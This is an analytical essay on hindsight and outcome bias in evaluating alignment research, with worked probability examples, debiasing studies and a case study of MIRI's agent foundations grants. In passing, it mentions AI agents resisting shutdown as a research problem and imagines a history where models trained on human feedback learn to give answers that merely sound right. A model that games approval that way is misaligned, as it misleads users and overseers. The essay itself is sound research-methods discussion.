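The trust assumption also matters. If the judge has reason to think the evidence was less reliable than it looked, the outcome shows less about what that evidence supported, so it justifies a smaller shift.

### When a result may count for or against a decision

The quality of a decision depends on more than the probabilities, so judges also need to know when its result is evidence of that quality. Baron and Hershey distinguish between what only the decider knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. They say the result should not affect the rating if the judge knows everything the decider knew, but can count indirectly in other cases.

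One case where the outcome should count is when the decider knew relevant things that the judge doesn't. A bad result then makes it more likely that the decider had reasons for caution and ignored them. Baron and Hershey say that if the result is all anyone knows, it is reasonable to begin by suspecting a bad decision, as people do after a space-shuttle accident. They think results are especially useful when deciders have a motive to mislead people about what they knew.

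Sanchirico applies the same idea to courts. He thinks outcomes are informative when the people on trial may have been able to know the risk and now can't or won't reveal all they knew. In one example he quotes, police officers carry out a search because of small signs that are hard to describe in court. If they find something illegal, it is more likely that the signs were there. Maggie Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, also argues that bad outcomes can be a sign of bad decision-making. Yet when Sanchirico searched the large legal literature on hindsight bias in 2003, he found only two acknowledgements that outcomes can legitimately be used this way, both in footnotes.

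By the same reasoning, the success of language models is stronger evidence about the judgment of people inside the leading laboratories than about the judgment of outsiders. Someone who saw unpublished training results in 2018 and bet heavily on larger models may have had better grounds than the public record suggests. But if the judge can get their memos, those are much better evidence than the result.

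Baron and Hershey also accept that people can learn from results when they will face similar decisions again. Drawing a red card from a deck of unknown composition is a reason to expect more red cards from it, but drawing one from an ordinary deck and putting it back is not. Funders can therefore use a failed project to revise their estimate of how often such projects succeed before making the next grant, without concluding that the last grant was a mistake.

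A result is no evidence of how much the decision-maker valued each possible outcome, so a failed safety project does not suggest that its funder cared little about safety.

### What one failure shows, and what one success shows

How much a result tells us about a decision depends on how often good and bad decisions lead to that result. Suppose good research bets succeed 20% of the time and poor ones 5%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates for alignment research. Suppose also that the judge, after reading the evidence from before the decision date, thinks a particular bet is as likely to have been good as poor.

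If it fails, the judge compares the failure rates, which are 80% for good bets and 95% for poor ones:

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

Most bets fail whether they are good or bad, so a failure lowers the chance that the bet was good only from 50% to about 46%.

A success reveals much more:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80.

The chance that it was a good bet rises to 80%. This still leaves one chance in five that a poor bet got lucky.

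The asymmetry comes from the low success rates. In a field where good bets succeed 80% of the time and poor ones 50%, a failure would lower the chance that a bet was good from 50% to about 29%, and a success would raise it only to about 62%. A judge therefore has to know how risky the work was meant to be. People who fund speculative research often say in advance that most of it will fail, in which case a failure is weak evidence against them.

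Repeated results can give some evidence of how well a funder chooses bets. Suppose a funder makes either only good bets or only poor ones, again with even odds at the start. Each failure multiplies the odds that the funder chooses well by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. After 12 failures, the chance that the funder chooses well is still about 11%, and it falls below 10% only after the 13th. A single success multiplies the odds by four, which offsets about eight failures.

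A funder with ten failures and one success may therefore look like a poor judge of research, even though a reasonable judge would be expected to have roughly that record. By the same arithmetic, a reasonable judge would be unlikely to have 30 failures and no successes if the projects failed for unrelated reasons.

### Ten failures with one cause

That condition often fails for alignment research. The calculation treats the bets as independent, meaning that once the judge knows how good they were, the result of one doesn't help predict the results of the others. But many bets of the 2010s depended on the same uncertain question of what kind of AI would come to dominate, so the arrival of language models decided many of them at once.

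Suppose a funder backed ten projects in 2015, all designed for AI systems that learn by acting in simulated worlds, but language models arrived first and all ten projects went unused. Suppose also that we had put the chance that the funder chooses well at 50%. If the ten failures were independent, that chance would fall to about 15%. But the funder made one guess about the future of AI and applied it ten times. If we are judging the funder on that guess, the ten failures count as one, and the chance falls only to 46%.

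The failures may carry even less weight. Suppose every project in the field, good or poor, depended on the same kind of AI arriving, and that this had a 40% chance of happening. If it arrived, good projects would succeed half the time and poor ones an eighth of the time, which gives the same overall success rates as before, 20% and 5%. If it didn't arrive, every project would fail. The judge would then learn nothing from a project's failure about whether it was good, so the chance that it was good would stay at 50%.

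The same caution applies to praise. Ten independent successes would make it almost certain that a researcher chooses projects well. But if all ten were methods for improving language models, and succeeded mainly because language models did, they are closer to one success, which raises the chance that the researcher chooses well from 50% to 80%. People who worked on neural networks in 2015, for whatever reason, now have long lists of influential papers, but those lists are weaker evidence of foresight than their length suggests.

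Several projects can succeed or fail for the same reason, so a judge can write down the main cause of each result and count causes instead of projects. Some failures will have separate causes. A theorem with a gap in its proof would have failed whichever kind of AI arrived, and so would an experiment that nobody could reproduce. A funder whose projects often failed in these ways has a worse record than one whose projects were sound but prepared for a kind of AI that never arrived.

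In most real cases, the outcomes of different projects are partly independent and partly due to a shared cause. For example, two theoretical projects may both have lost their expected application when language models arrived, while one also produced mathematics that other people use. The judge can give each result some weight of its own, as long as the total weight for the group stays well below what independent results would justify.

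### Right for the wrong reasons

A success can also mislead when it happens in a way the researcher didn't expect. Suppose two people predicted in 2015 that computers would write passable essays within ten years. One expected engineers to write down the rules of grammar and a large store of facts by hand. The other expected a neural network to learn to write from an enormous collection of text. The prediction came true, but only the second person was right about how it would happen. Anyone who wanted to know in 2025 what computers would do next had more reason to ask the second person.

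Roese and Vohs warn that hindsight narrows people's attention to one causal explanation of the past when others are also reasonable. This makes it easy to overlook the difference between these two forecasters. Readers now know why computers can write essays, so when they find an old prediction, they may assume its author had the same explanation in mind.

A success can be stronger evidence that a bet was good if it came about in the way the researcher predicted. In the earlier example, suppose 15% of good bets succeed in the predicted way and 5% succeed in some other way, which together make up their 20% success rate. Of poor bets, 1% succeed in the predicted way and 4% in some other way, for a total of 5%. A success in the predicted way then raises the chance that the bet was good from 50% to 15/16, or about 94%. A success in some other way raises it only to 5/9, or about 56%. A judge who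 knows only that the bet succeeded would put the chance at 80% in both cases.

To compare a predicted mechanism with what happened, the judge needs a description of it from before the decision date. Breaking the description into steps lets the judge check each one separately. For example, a researcher might have written that networks would improve with more data, that a network trained to predict text would therefore pick up general knowledge, and that people could then train it to follow instructions. Getting all three right is far more impressive than predicting that "learning will beat rules", which is vague enough to fit almost any success of the past decade.

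Reviewers should also check whether a method worked for the purpose its researchers predicted. If a method meant for supervising very advanced AI makes chatbots more helpful, that is only weak evidence that the researchers were right about supervision, because the method could have helped chatbots even if their main argument was wrong.

The reasons for a failure need checking too. A researcher may have written in 2015 that a project would probably succeed if AI systems had explicit goals, and would be useless if large neural networks came to dominate. If the project then failed for that reason, the researcher understood what it depended on and at most misjudged the odds. Another researcher's project may have failed because of a flaw that any colleague could have found in a week. Both would appear as failures in a list of results, but only the second is strong evidence of poor judgment.

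## Reducing the biases once the outcome is known

People judging research from 2016 cannot forget that language models succeeded, but they can reduce how much this knowledge distorts their judgment. Psychologists have tested several techniques, mostly against hindsight bias and less often against outcome bias. The aim is to remove only the unreasonable part of the outcome's effect on judgment, since, as Hedden warns, the outcome can also provide information about the old evidence.

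### Telling people to ignore the outcome

The easiest technique is to ask people to disregard what they know about the outcome. Yudkowsky's essay describes a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, in which people judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Under the instructions, the city was negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was above 10%. Of the people who did not know whether a flood had happened, 24% thought the city needed to take precautions. Of those who knew it had, 57% found the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood but was explicitly warned to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

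*Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) reviews other attempts to reduce hindsight bias, including paying people for accuracy, holding them accountable for their judgments, explaining the bias to them, and giving them feedback before they tried again. None of these reduced the bias, and neither did having a group discuss the case until it agreed. Gordon compares the bias to an optical illusion, which people still see after learning that it is one.

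Hindsight bias disappears when people learn that the outcome they heard about was false, according to *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016). This can't help when the outcome is real, as the success of language models is, but it is a reason to check smaller claims, such as a rumour that nobody ever used a project's results, before judging the project.

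In one recent experiment, telling people to disregard the outcome reduced hindsight bias. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked 52 psychology students to rate, from 0 to 100, the risk that a young man who had served a prison sentence for murdering his mother would offend again. Students who read only his case gave an average rating of 57, while those who also learned that he later committed a violent offence gave 78. A third group learned of the offence but was told to disregard it, because nobody could have known about it when he was released. Their average was 64, so the instruction removed about two thirds of the difference.

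Only 16 students received that instruction, and the results are compatible with a remaining bias of zero to about 18 points. The students whose answers averaged 78 may not have realised that they should ignore the later offence. An instruction can easily correct that misunderstanding without helping people who understand the task and still can't do it. A judge of old research should still state the decision date and the rule about later evidence, since this takes one sentence.

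Weber and colleagues also tested 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who worked with offenders. Their average ratings were 45 without the outcome, 50 with it, and 45 with both the outcome and the instruction. This may mean that experts resist the bias, though the sample was too small to rule out an effect almost as large as the students'. Weber and colleagues suggest that forensic experts learn to be careful because peers, lawyers and judges regularly challenge their assessments. Alignment researchers seldom get this training. They may wait ten years to find out whether a line of research succeeded, and then disagree about the answer.

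### Explaining how things could have gone otherwise

The "consider the opposite" technique, in which the judge explains how a different result could have come about, has better evidence behind it. Slovic and Fischhoff tested it in their 1977 experiments on judgments of scientific studies. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the bias shrank but did not disappear when people who knew a study's result had to explain how it could have come out the other way.

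The best-known test, *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues, 1988), gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history and three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing the answer. Others learned the answer and then said what they would have estimated without knowing it. Some of the clinicians first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be right. Arkes, quoted by Ness Labs, says this reduced the bias by 71%. For example, if learning the answer had raised the average estimate for the correct diagnosis by 10 points, giving reasons would have reduced that increase to about 3 points.

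Roese and Vohs think the exercise works because people otherwise stop at the first explanation that comes to mind. Looking for a second one reminds them of facts that didn't fit the first. The clinicians had a list of diagnoses to work from, but someone judging old research has to find the alternatives, which the evidence file should already list.

The judge has to write the reasons down. Gordon reports that merely asking people to keep other outcomes in mind had no effect. The exercise also failed in one experiment with professional judges who were evaluating auditors, perhaps because their experience made them unwilling to consider hypothetical cases.

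Some thoughts about what might have been make hindsight bias worse. Roese and Vohs give the example "If she had trained harder, she would have won the match", which neatly explains why she lost. Similarly, "If alignment researchers had talked to more engineers, they would have seen language models coming" makes the success of language models look even more predictable. It would be more useful to describe how language models might have stalled, or how something else might have overtaken them.

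#### Why two alternatives are better than ten

Trying to list as many alternative outcomes as possible can increase a judge's hindsight bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested this with Fischhoff's account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas. In their second experiment, students who did not know who had won gave one side an average 48% chance of winning. Students who had read that this side won gave it 58%. Those who also listed two ways the other side could have won gave it 54%, while those who tried to list ten gave it 68%. Trying to list ten alternatives roughly doubled the bias, from 10 points to 20.

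The students asked for ten alternatives listed about nine on average and found it hard. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives, and concluded that the actual outcome must have been likely. Each group had only about 20 students, and the results for those asked for two alternatives did not differ reliably from the results for those asked for none. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against asking for long lists than in favor of asking for short ones.

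How people explain the difficulty of listing alternatives also matters. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports experiments in which people listed 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 again increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. If someone who started following AI in 2023 can't think of a plausible rival to language models, the reason may be that they don't know much about the field in 2016. Roese and Vohs recommend listing two or three alternatives at most.

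#### A recent test with research results

Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 112 online workers and one with 166 psychology students. Participants read about four studies, such as one on television and language delay in children. Some read only about the study, some also read the results, and some read both the results and an explanation of them. Everyone then had to say how each study could have come out differently. Knowing the results had little consistent effect on how surprising people found them or how likely they thought the studies were to replicate.

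Munnich and colleagues suggest that explaining an alternative may have removed the bias from everyone, but the experiments can't confirm this because no group skipped that step. The experiments may instead have hidden a bias in the other groups, because the people who did not know the results had to start by explaining why the real result might occur, which could have made it seem more likely to them.

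In *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes*, Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues designed an exercise in which people learn how one group in a study performed, estimate the other group's performance, write down possible causes, and only then see the answer. A judge can practise on old papers by covering up the results and guessing them, to find out how hard they were to predict. Even a judge who knows that language models succeeded can do this, because few people remember the results of a particular experiment from 2017.

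### Using numbers and documents from the time

Kneer and Skoczen compared three ways of reducing the effect of an outcome on judgments of probability and blame. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned what happened made little difference, and asking them to think about other outcomes helped somewhat. Giving them an expert's estimate of how likely the harm had been beforehand helped most.

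The nearest substitute for the true probability that scaling would work is an estimate from the time, such as a dated forecast or the answers to the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. No expert can supply the true probability, and one who estimated it today would be subject to hindsight bias too. The judge can write down the earlier estimate first and then explain any departure from it. If the verdict depends on a 60% chance of something that informed people in 2016 put at 15%, the judge has to say what those people overlooked.

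It may also help to read what researchers were reading at the time. Medical Xpress (2012) describes an experiment in which one group tried to identify blurry photographs and another group estimated how often they had succeeded. The estimates were more accurate when the evaluators looked at the same parts of the photographs as the people who had struggled with them, and showing evaluators where the first group had looked reduced the bias. A photograph is much simpler than a field of research, but the finding is a reason to read the papers that people were discussing in 2016, including those that led nowhere, rather than only the ones that later became famous.

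A large file of documents can itself increase hindsight bias. Gordon cites a 1981 study by Pennington in which a longer description of an event produced more hindsight bias than a short one, probably because it gave people more details to fit into a story. A judge can counter this by grouping documents by the approach they supported, so that the evidence for the losing approaches stays together.

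Gordon also suggests adapting a method that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed for forecasts. The judge finds a group of similar cases and how often they succeeded, makes an intuitive estimate for the case in question, and then moves it towards the average for the group:

adjusted estimate = group average + r × (intuitive estimate − group average),

where r runs from 0, for intuition that is worthless, to 1, for intuition that is perfectly reliable. Suppose that one in ten comparable approaches to AI achieved what its supporters hoped, the judge feels that language models had a 60% chance, and r is 0.3. The adjusted estimate is 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 25%. The hard part is choosing the group, because hindsight can influence that choice as well. Gordon found no version of the method designed for hindsight bias, so its benefit there is a guess.

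### Judging a success and a failure side by side

Seeing a success and a failure together can make the role of luck obvious if the cases are otherwise identical. When Kneer and Skoczen showed the same people both versions of the strawberry farmer's story, the effect of the flood on blame fell from d = 0.70 to d = 0.49. Most people blamed the farmers equally, but only about half thought they deserved equal punishment. A funder might similarly agree that two researchers made equally good choices and still renew only the successful one's grant.

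Comparing cases can increase outcome bias when they differ in more than their outcomes. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, asked people to evaluate someone whose fair intentions led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both together. The researchers had expected the comparison to reduce outcome bias, but people gave the results more weight when they judged both. The same happened when people recommended how to allocate money to investment managers. Drawing attention to the intentions before revealing the results reduced the bias, which suggests that the results had been distracting people from the intentions.

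One of the four authors is Francesca Gino, whose other papers have raised concerns about falsified data. According to Many Co-Authors' *Overcoming The Outcome Bias*, a record of how the data were handled, her three co-authors say she did not help collect data for any of these experiments.

Agent foundations and learning from human feedback differ in their aims, methods and people as well as their results. Someone looking at both may end up comparing their results, because those are the easiest to compare. A better comparison is between one project and an invented version of it with a different outcome. The judge writes a page about a 2015 grant, covering only what happened up to the decision date, then adds two endings, one in which the work becomes standard and one in which nobody uses it. The page is the same in both versions, so nothing in it can justify different ratings.

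The finding about intentions suggests that a judge comparing two real projects should first read why each group chose its project and rate that reasoning in writing, and only then look at the results.

### Assessors who do not know the result

An assessor who doesn't know the outcome can't be biased by it. Gordon describes an exercise used to train Israeli intelligence officers. Trainees receive reports much like those available before the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973, altered just enough to hide their origin, and estimate the chance of an attack. Year after year they fail to predict the war, although Israelis widely regard it as an intelligence failure that better officers would have avoided. Gordon heard about the exercise from colleagues who had served, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it shows how an assessment made without knowing the outcome could work.

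Disguising the AI of 2016 would be much harder. Anyone who knows enough to assess a proposal on neural networks also knows how they developed afterwards. The assessor may recognise the methods even if the organiser removes their names, and changing the technical details may mean that the evidence no longer supports the same conclusion.

It is easier to hide part of the outcome from assessors than all of it. An assessor who knows that language models became the dominant approach to AI may not know whether a particular grant from 2016 led to anything, so a funder can remove the results, the applicants' names and any mention of later reputation from the material it provides. A mathematician from another field can check whether a proposal's conclusions follow from its assumptions without knowing which assumptions later failed. Neither can judge how likely the rise of language models looked in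 2016, but they can assess the quality of the argument, which is often what people disagree about.

#### Language models as uninformed judges

A language model trained only on text from before 2017 would have no information about what happened afterwards. Some models happen to have a similar cutoff. GPT-2, for instance, was trained on web pages that people had linked to by the end of 2017. But GPT-2 is far too weak to follow a research proposal, and the models that could assess one well were trained on text about what has happened since.

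Researchers have begun to deliberately train models on old text. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues built a series of models, each trained only on text available up to a given date. They built them for financial research, where a model trained on text that reveals which shares rose is useless for testing a forecasting method. Such models are trained on less text than the leading ones, which limits how well they reason.

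Asking a current model to pretend that it is 2016 repeats the instruction that failed with people, which was to judge as if they didn't know the outcome. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024), Sarkar and Vafa found that models' answers reflected later knowledge when the task was to identify risks from old company earnings calls or predict election winners from candidates' biographies. They also found problems with trying to prevent this by changing the prompt.

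A model trained only on old text can still pick up information about later events. A web page dated 2015 may contain a paragraph that someone added in 2021. Developers usually train a model further to answer questions, and the examples they use may come from people who know about later events or from models trained on more recent text. The question can also hint at the outcome. A prompt that asks only whether larger text-prediction models might lead to general AI suggests that something interesting came of them.

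A judge can test a model for leaks of later information by asking about events that nobody could have predicted. Suppose a model is meant to have no information from after 2016, and it answers 100 yes-or-no questions about later events, each of which looked like an even bet at the time. It should get about 50 right. If it gets 65 or more, which would happen by luck about once in 500 attempts, later information has probably leaked into it. A score near 50 suggests little has leaked about those events, but more may have leaked about AI than about any other subject.

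Even if no later information leaked into a model's training data, its estimate would be only one more opinion. The estimate would depend on which old documents the model was trained on, and public text may make the field of 2016 look more sceptical than it was. The model would be most useful for comparisons, such as checking whether it ranks two disguised proposals the same way as people who know what happened.

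### An alternative history, worked in full

Writing an alternative history is a longer form of the "consider the opposite" technique. The judge describes how a different kind of AI could have led to general AI first, then asks which research people would now praise. For a decision date at the end of 2016, two histories are enough, and everything in them after that date is invented.

**Simulated worlds come first.** By the end of 2016, DeepMind's agents have learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score, and AlphaGo has beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind and OpenAI have just released collections of simulated environments for training agents. In 2018 a laboratory finds that agents trained on thousands of varied tasks learn new ones much faster. By 2021 its agents cooperate, use tools and follow simple spoken orders. Networks that predict text keep improving, but they lose track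 of long tasks, and companies use them mainly for translation. In 2025 an agent that has practised in simulated offices can learn most desk jobs within a day.

People in this imagined 2026 find the result easy to explain. They say that intelligence evolved in animals that had to act, so a machine that only read about the world was never going to understand it, and they wonder why anyone spent years on text. They praise the researchers who worked in 2016 on agents that explore without causing damage or that don't resist being switched off. They also praise early work on learning from human feedback, because it is hard to write a scoring rule for good conduct in an office.

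**Hand-built reasoning comes first.** Programmers have been storing everyday facts as logical statements since the 1980s, notably in the Cyc project, and by 2016 computers can check long mathematical proofs. Neural networks recognise images well but make baffling mistakes. In 2019 a team uses networks only to turn text and images into logical statements, and leaves the reasoning to a program that checks every step. Companies like the program because they can see why it reached each conclusion. By 2025 the program plans experiments and writes software with far fewer errors than people make.

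In this version of 2026, logical uncertainty looks like the central problem that a few people saw early, because the system has explicit beliefs and limited time for proofs. Critics ask how supporters of larger networks could have ignored obvious warnings about the networks' reliability.

| Research under way by 2016 | Language models first (what happened) | Simulated worlds first | Hand-built reasoning first |
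|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Often called a waste | Probably little used | Praised as foresight |
| Agents that explore safely and accept being switched off | Some credit, growing as AI agents spread | Praised as foresight | Some credit |
| Learning from human feedback | Praised as foresight | Praised, for a different use | Little used |
| An invented theorem with a gap that a colleague pointed out in 2015 | Criticized | Criticized | Criticized |

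Every column uses the same evidence from 2016, so any change in the verdict along a row comes from the outcome. After filling in such a table, the judge goes back to the original verdict and removes any reason that depends only on which kind of AI was later developed.

#### Keeping the exercise from excusing everything

Writing alternative histories can replace a harsh bias with a lenient one, because someone with enough imagination could invent one in which almost any project turns out to be vital. The table includes the theorem with a gap as a check against this. Before starting, the judge picks a project that informed people had good reason to reject at the time. If an alternative history makes that project look wise, the history is too favorable.

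Each history also has to start from documents in the evidence file and follow a route that somebody then thought possible. And it needs a credence. Suppose the judge decides that in 2016 simulated worlds had a 45% chance of coming first and hand-built reasoning had 10%, with the remaining 45% going to language models and everything else. Suppose also that a project on safe exploration would be worth 10 units if simulated worlds came first, and a project on logical uncertainty would be worth 30 if hand-built reasoning did. If neither had any value otherwise, their expected values would be

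0.45 × 10 = 4.5 and 0.10 × 30 = 3.

At the same cost, safe exploration was the better bet, even though logical uncertainty would have proved more valuable in one possible history. A defender could reply that the theory was meant to apply to any advanced AI. If it were also worth 3 units in all the other cases, its expected value would rise to 3 + 0.90 × 3 = 5.7, making it the better bet. These figures are all invented, but they make a vague defence more specific. It depends on how much people had reason to expect from the theory if AI did not use explicit logic, and documents from 2016 can help to answer that.

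The judge should do the same for successful projects. For learning from human feedback, this means writing a history in which language models still come first but the method fails, perhaps because people reward answers that merely sound right and the models become too unreliable to sell. If such a failure seemed likely in 2016, the people who backed the method took a larger risk than its success now suggests.

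### The techniques compared

| Technique | Evidence | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the outcome | Little or no effect in most experiments; helped one small group of students | One sentence | People understand it but can't follow it |
| Consider the opposite | Cut the bias by 71% among clinicians; weaker or unclear results elsewhere | Under an hour, given a list of alternatives | Backfires if the judge tries to find too many |
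| A probability from the time | An expert's figure worked best of three methods in one set of experiments | A search for dated forecasts | Nobody knows the true probability |
| Average for similar cases | Untested against hindsight bias | Collecting the cases | Hindsight influences which cases seem similar |
| One project with two endings | Reduced the effect on blame, but did not remove it | A page of writing for each project | The judge knows which ending is real |
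| Two different projects side by side | Increased outcome bias, unless attention went to intentions first | Low | Results are the easiest thing to compare |
| Assessors who don't know the result | Anecdotal, from intelligence training | High: disguising documents and finding assessors | Experts recognise the case |
| Language model trained on old text | Tests in finance and elections found leaks in ordinary models | High: training and checking a model | Leaked knowledge, or reasoning too weak for the task |
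| Alternative history | Indirect, from consider the opposite | Several hours | Makes every bet look defensible |

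## Two lines of research judged by the same procedure

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote an essay comparing agent foundations with learning from human feedback. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million that year. Dewey attached numbers to several of his opinions and said he wanted to leave a clear snapshot of what he believed at that point, though he thought parts of it were probably mistaken even on the evidence he already had. With his essay, a judge can use the same decision date and much of the same evidence for both cases.

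### The case for agent foundations in 2017

Agent foundations researchers wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, a theory of learning for a machine that is part of the world it studies, and a theory of decisions for agents whose choices others can predict. They also wanted to know how an agent could reason reliably about a more powerful one without simulating it. Ideally, the answers would combine into a full description of an AI system pursuing a goal, whether or not any computer could run it.

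Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down why this would make AI safer. The version he found most convincing went as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a good account of how such a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
3. Even a minor mistake is likely to be catastrophic.
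4. Designers should therefore understand reasoning and decision-making deeply before they build such a system.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called this a decent summary but weakened the third step. He thought some early design choices look small but make the finished system very hard to align. He compared them to a decision the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length first. Programmers still introduce security holes because of that choice. Soares did not expect every flaw to cause a disaster. He thought a careful team that failed would most likely end up with a system that did not work at all, or one it could see was misaligned but did not know how to fix.

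Both men pointed to earlier successes of basic theory. Dewey mentioned Maxwell, Einstein and Turing, and Soares mentioned Shannon, Turing and Bayes. These examples show that such work can be enormously valuable, but not how often it is, because nobody lists the theories that produced nothing useful.

### Dewey's objections and credences

Dewey mainly doubted whether the theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. The closest existing theory was AIXI, an imaginary agent that no computer can run. It considers every computable explanation of what it observes, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI hoped its theory would do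 much more than inspire researchers.

He gave about a 25% chance that agent foundations would apply to advanced AI. Much of that 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. If advanced AI arrived soon, he thought, it would probably resemble that machine learning, and agent foundations would fit it badly.

He also noticed that few AI researchers supported the work, though he knew this could be misleading. He believed MIRI had greatly advanced the philosophy of decision-making even though few philosophers had taken up its ideas, which he blamed on poor communication and MIRI's position outside universities. He decided this explanation probably did not hold for AI researchers, because Open Philanthropy's technical advisers understood the alignment problem, had discussed it with him at length, and were also unconvinced by the work.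 Their assessment was probably his most important single piece of evidence on this point.

These two doubts led him to put about a 20% chance on agent foundations significantly helping people build aligned AI, if the research reached a high level of maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research. He did not go much lower because he respected the people at MIRI who disagreed with him and thought it would be wrong to give their view only a 1% chance.

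Even at 10%, Dewey wanted somebody to pay for the work. Few other funders would, and MIRI could have used more money immediately. But he expected most of the value of his grants to come from drawing more people into the field, and agent foundations attracted few AI researchers. He concluded that MIRI was already about the right size.

### The outside review and the grants

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially difficult to evaluate in 2016, so it organised reviews of five results that MIRI considered among its best. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and the funder's advisers took part. Some reviewers found some of the work novel and impressive, but the funder concluded that the work would probably reduce the risk from AI less than other technical research would.

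The reviewers and advisers had little work to judge, because MIRI had published only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. A MIRI staff member later wrote that they should have explained more carefully why the papers mattered, and that they had not expected the funder to rely so heavily on its own advisers' reviews.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) also reports a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning. This is better evidence of foresight than a plain prediction of failure, because it specifies the circumstances in which the work would fail.

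Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and, in October 2017, $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) explains that the first grant was small partly because the funder could not judge the technical quality of the research. One reason for the increase was a new result called logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. No practical betting strategy can win unlimited money against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the funder as saying that it had received a very positive review of the result from an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety, and that it had not previously found anyone with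 comparable qualifications who was so enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2,652,500 over two years.

Richard Ngo thinks these grants were far too small and that the funder was following prestige. Besides the $30 million for OpenAI, the funder gave almost $10 million to university groups in 2017, so MIRI received about 9% of the total. Ngo objects that Dewey was deferring to the taste of researchers who did not yet take the risk from general AI seriously. This is a fair criticism of Dewey's argument about drawing people into the field, but it is weaker against his credence, which by his account depended most on advisers who did take alignment seriously.

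Ngo also argues that MIRI's early warnings about AI showed a deep understanding of the problem, so a funder looking for rare, large successes should have given it more than enough money. But people who correctly identify a danger can still be wrong about how to remove it. Trusting MIRI's research plans because of its warnings would repeat the mistake Ngo attributes to people who trusted OpenAI's plans because of Christiano's forecasts.

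### What MIRI did next

By the time of the October 2017 grant, MIRI had moved much of its effort to a new, mostly private programme that it had begun early that year. The researchers were looking for ways to build AI without gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments by which neural networks learn. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

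MIRI was still working on agent foundations when it made this announcement, though readers can easily take the announcement as its verdict on that research. One commenter read it as a turn away from the kind of research MIRI had done before 2017, and another replied that MIRI was scaling back the newer programme and still working on agent foundations. That year its researchers published Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. They also published infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.

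MIRI's agent foundations team did not grow in 2021 or 2022. In 2023 MIRI decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research, partly because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2024) reported that MIRI had closed the team and that he had been out of work for a little over a month. In December MIRI (2024) wrote that progress had been far too slow to prevent disaster, though it still supported some alignment research.

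The 2017 and 2019 grants were for general support, and the private programme was MIRI's largest focus in those years. Much of the money therefore probably paid for research that Dewey had not assessed. That programme's failure is evidence about MIRI's choice of projects, but it is only weak evidence about whether Dewey judged agent foundations correctly.

### What the failure can show

Developers of leading AI systems do not build them on agent foundations, but this doesn't show whether Dewey's low credence was right, because his forecasts depended on conditions that were not met. His 20% was conditional on the research reaching maturity and other alignment research remaining small. MIRI shifted its attention in the year he wrote and closed the team seven years later, while other alignment research grew enormously. His 10% drops the second condition but keeps the first, so it remains untested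 too.

Suppose a judge ignores this problem and treats the research as mature. Compare a sceptic who gave it a 10% chance of helping with an imagined advocate who gave it 40%. The sceptic expected no help with probability 0.90 and the advocate with probability 0.60. If the judge began by thinking that either was equally likely to have the better estimate, the failure changes the odds to

0.90 : 0.60 = 60 : 40.

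The judge should now favour the sceptic, but only slightly. A success would have changed the odds to 10:40, an 80% chance that the advocate had the better estimate.

Restoring the condition that the research matures in time weakens the evidence further. Let *m* be the chance that it matures in time and *p* the chance that it helps if it does. The chance of seeing no help is 1 − *mp*. If both people put *m* at 25%, a figure invented for the example, the sceptic expected no help with probability 0.975 and the advocate with probability 0.90. The odds become 52:48 in the sceptic's favour, so the judge has learned almost nothing about which of them was right.

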